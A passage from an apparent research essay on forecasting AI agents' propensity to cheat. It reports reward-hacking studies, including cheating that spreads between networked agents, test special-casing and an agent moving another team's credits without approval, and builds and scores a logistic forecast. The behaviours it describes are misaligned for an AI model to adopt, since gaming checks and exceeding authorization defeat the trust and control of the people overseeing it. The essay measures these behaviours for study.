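The choice of models matters as well. The standard deviation of the family averages rose from 9 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 31 in the second half of 2026, so a study done in 2025 would probably have found that the family mattered less.

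Some situations change behavior far more than a threat in a prompt does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* describes 17 experiments on six models, in which agents could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The effect lasted when agents moved to a new problem with an empty record. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen nothing. A forecast based on how a model behaves alone could be badly wrong once the model joins a team.

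### Building one forecast

A forecaster can use both kinds of evidence by starting from the model's record and adjusting for the situation. In an earlier experiment, an agent's team was running out of cloud-computing credits. Suppose a company plans to use Claude Opus 5.5 for that agent's job. The forecaster wants to estimate the probability that the model will move credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

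A forecaster first checks whether the agent can make the transfer. If its account can't access other teams' credits, the forecast is zero, or slightly above zero in case the forecaster missed a route. If the transfer is possible, the forecaster then checks whether it would help. When scaling down services covers the whole shortfall, the agent gains almost nothing by breaking the rule.

The forecaster should next look at the same model's record on tasks as similar as possible to the job. For long jobs, the best match may be a benchmark such as the one in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which links tasks into chains and includes shortcuts such as skipping a verification step. The forecaster should also find out how the researchers counted cheating. AISI, for example, treats its cheating rates for hacking exercises as lower-bound estimates because its automated monitor may miss some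 cases.

If nobody has tested the model, the forecaster can use measurements of its predecessor or a cross-model average like Blandfort and Pawar's. If there are no relevant measurements, they can ask a model how often capable AI agents in general would make the transfer, and allow a wide margin of error.

The last step is to adjust for features of the job that were absent when researchers measured the record, such as a blocked honest route or limits that the agent can no longer see. These steps can be written as one formula. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

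P = 0 if the action is unavailable

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + bB + lL)) otherwise

B is 1 if the honest route is blocked and 0 if it is open. L is 1 if the agent can no longer see its limits and 0 if it can. The model term m is the log odds of the action in an ordinary situation, and b and l are the amounts that the two changes add to those log odds. The logistic function keeps the forecast between 0 and 1. It also lets the same change in the situation have a large effect on a model that often considers cheating and a small effect on one that hardly ever does.

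Published rates supply a value for each term. Gray Swan's 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 gives

m = ln(0.041/0.959) ≈ −3.15

In the experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, blocking the honest route raised shortcut use from 4 to 37 of 210 runs. That multiplied the odds by about 11, so b is ln(11), or 2.40. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, hiding the limits raised violations from 9.33 to 55 percent when a forbidden action was available. The odds rose about 12-fold, and l is 2.47. The formula then gives these forecasts:

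| Situation | Forecast for Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Transfer impossible | 0% |
| Honest route open, limits visible | 4% |
| Honest route blocked, limits visible | 32% |
| Honest route open, limits lost | 34% |
| Honest route blocked, limits lost | 85% |

The uncertainty in the starting rate alone makes these figures very rough. Gray Swan's confidence interval for that rate runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The forecast for a blocked route would be 12 percent at the low end and 48 percent at the high end, instead of 32.

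### Where borrowed numbers go wrong

Another reason to doubt the 32 percent figure is that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of its coding episodes, even though contradictory tests made it impossible to pass every test honestly. A forecaster who knew this should put the probability well below 32 percent, although moving credits is a different act from special-casing a test.

The borrowed value of b averages ten models that behaved very differently. Two Gemini models took the shortcut in 17 percent of all their runs in that experiment, and the other eight did so in about 2 percent of theirs. The formula multiplies every model's odds by 11, but the true multiplier for a Claude model could be much smaller.

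Adjusting can also count the same effect twice. If some of Gray Swan's scenarios already had a blocked honest route, its 4.1 percent includes part of the effect that b adds. The double counting is more obvious with the coding study, where every episode had a contradictory test, so someone forecasting a similar task should use a version's rate from that study without adjusting it.

The value of l is no more reliable. The starting rate of 9.33 percent came entirely from one unusual task. On the ten further tasks, the rate with visible limits was zero, and no multiplier can turn odds of zero into a positive number. A common fix is to add half a case to each count, but the result then depends heavily on that adjustment.

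Records of real work could also mislead a forecaster about l. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent already doing something forbidden may have little incentive to restate the rule when it summarizes its work. The cheating would then have caused the omission, and counting how often the two occur together would exaggerate how much cheating results from lost limits.

The 85 percent forecast has the weakest support. It assumes that a blocked route and lost limits each multiply the odds by the same amount whether or not the other is present. Ying and colleagues designed their tasks to leave the agent an authorized way to proceed, so their results don't test this combination.

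### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability forecast was from what happened. For each run, we subtract the outcome (1 if the agent took the action, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast and square the difference, then average over the runs. Zero is perfect, and lower scores are better. If the forecast is always f and the action occurs in a share p of the runs, the score is

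(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

A model's "I would not" amounts to a forecast of zero, which scores p, the share of runs in which the agent makes the transfer. Any forecast f above zero beats the denial if p is more than half of f. For example, a forecast of 32 percent does better than the denial if the agent makes the transfer in more than 16 percent of runs, and worse if it does so less often.

Three models have rates reported from both the tracker and the coding study. We can treat the tracker as the record and the coding episodes as the job, and score each forecast with and without the adjustment for a blocked route:

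| Model | Actual cheating in coding | Score of tracker rate alone | Score of adjusted forecast | Score of "I would not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2% | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Forecasting from the record alone worked best. The adjustment raised the forecast for Claude Opus 5 from 14 to 64 percent, and the combined forecast was slightly worse than believing every denial. Three models are too few to reject the formula, and the coding study came before the tracker, so this is a consistency check rather than a true prediction. The result still suggests leaving out a borrowed adjustment, or shrinking it greatly, until someone has measured its effect on the model in question.

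The record by itself can be tested on a larger scale, using the published rates for the 38 versions with a predecessor. Predicting zero every time scores 0.64. Predicting the overall average every time scores 0.23, although a forecaster wouldn't have known that average in advance. Predicting each version's rate from its predecessor's scores 0.19. Even a forecaster who knew each version's exact rate would score 0.12, because episodes of the same version vary.

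A forecast of zero was more accurate than the predecessor's rate for only five of the 38 versions: Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Qwen3.8 Max. All five came out in or after July 2026. If rates stay low, denials will increasingly be correct, and so will forecasts based on the previous version, once that version's rate is also low.

The Brier score is much less useful for rare events. If an agent does something disastrous in 1 run out of 1,000, forecasts of zero and 1 percent both score about 0.001, yet a company might act very differently on them. Ozer and colleagues suggest combining a version's propensity with how widely people use it. By that measure, a version that cheats in 13 percent of episodes and has millions of users may do more harm than one that cheats in 90 percent and has very few.
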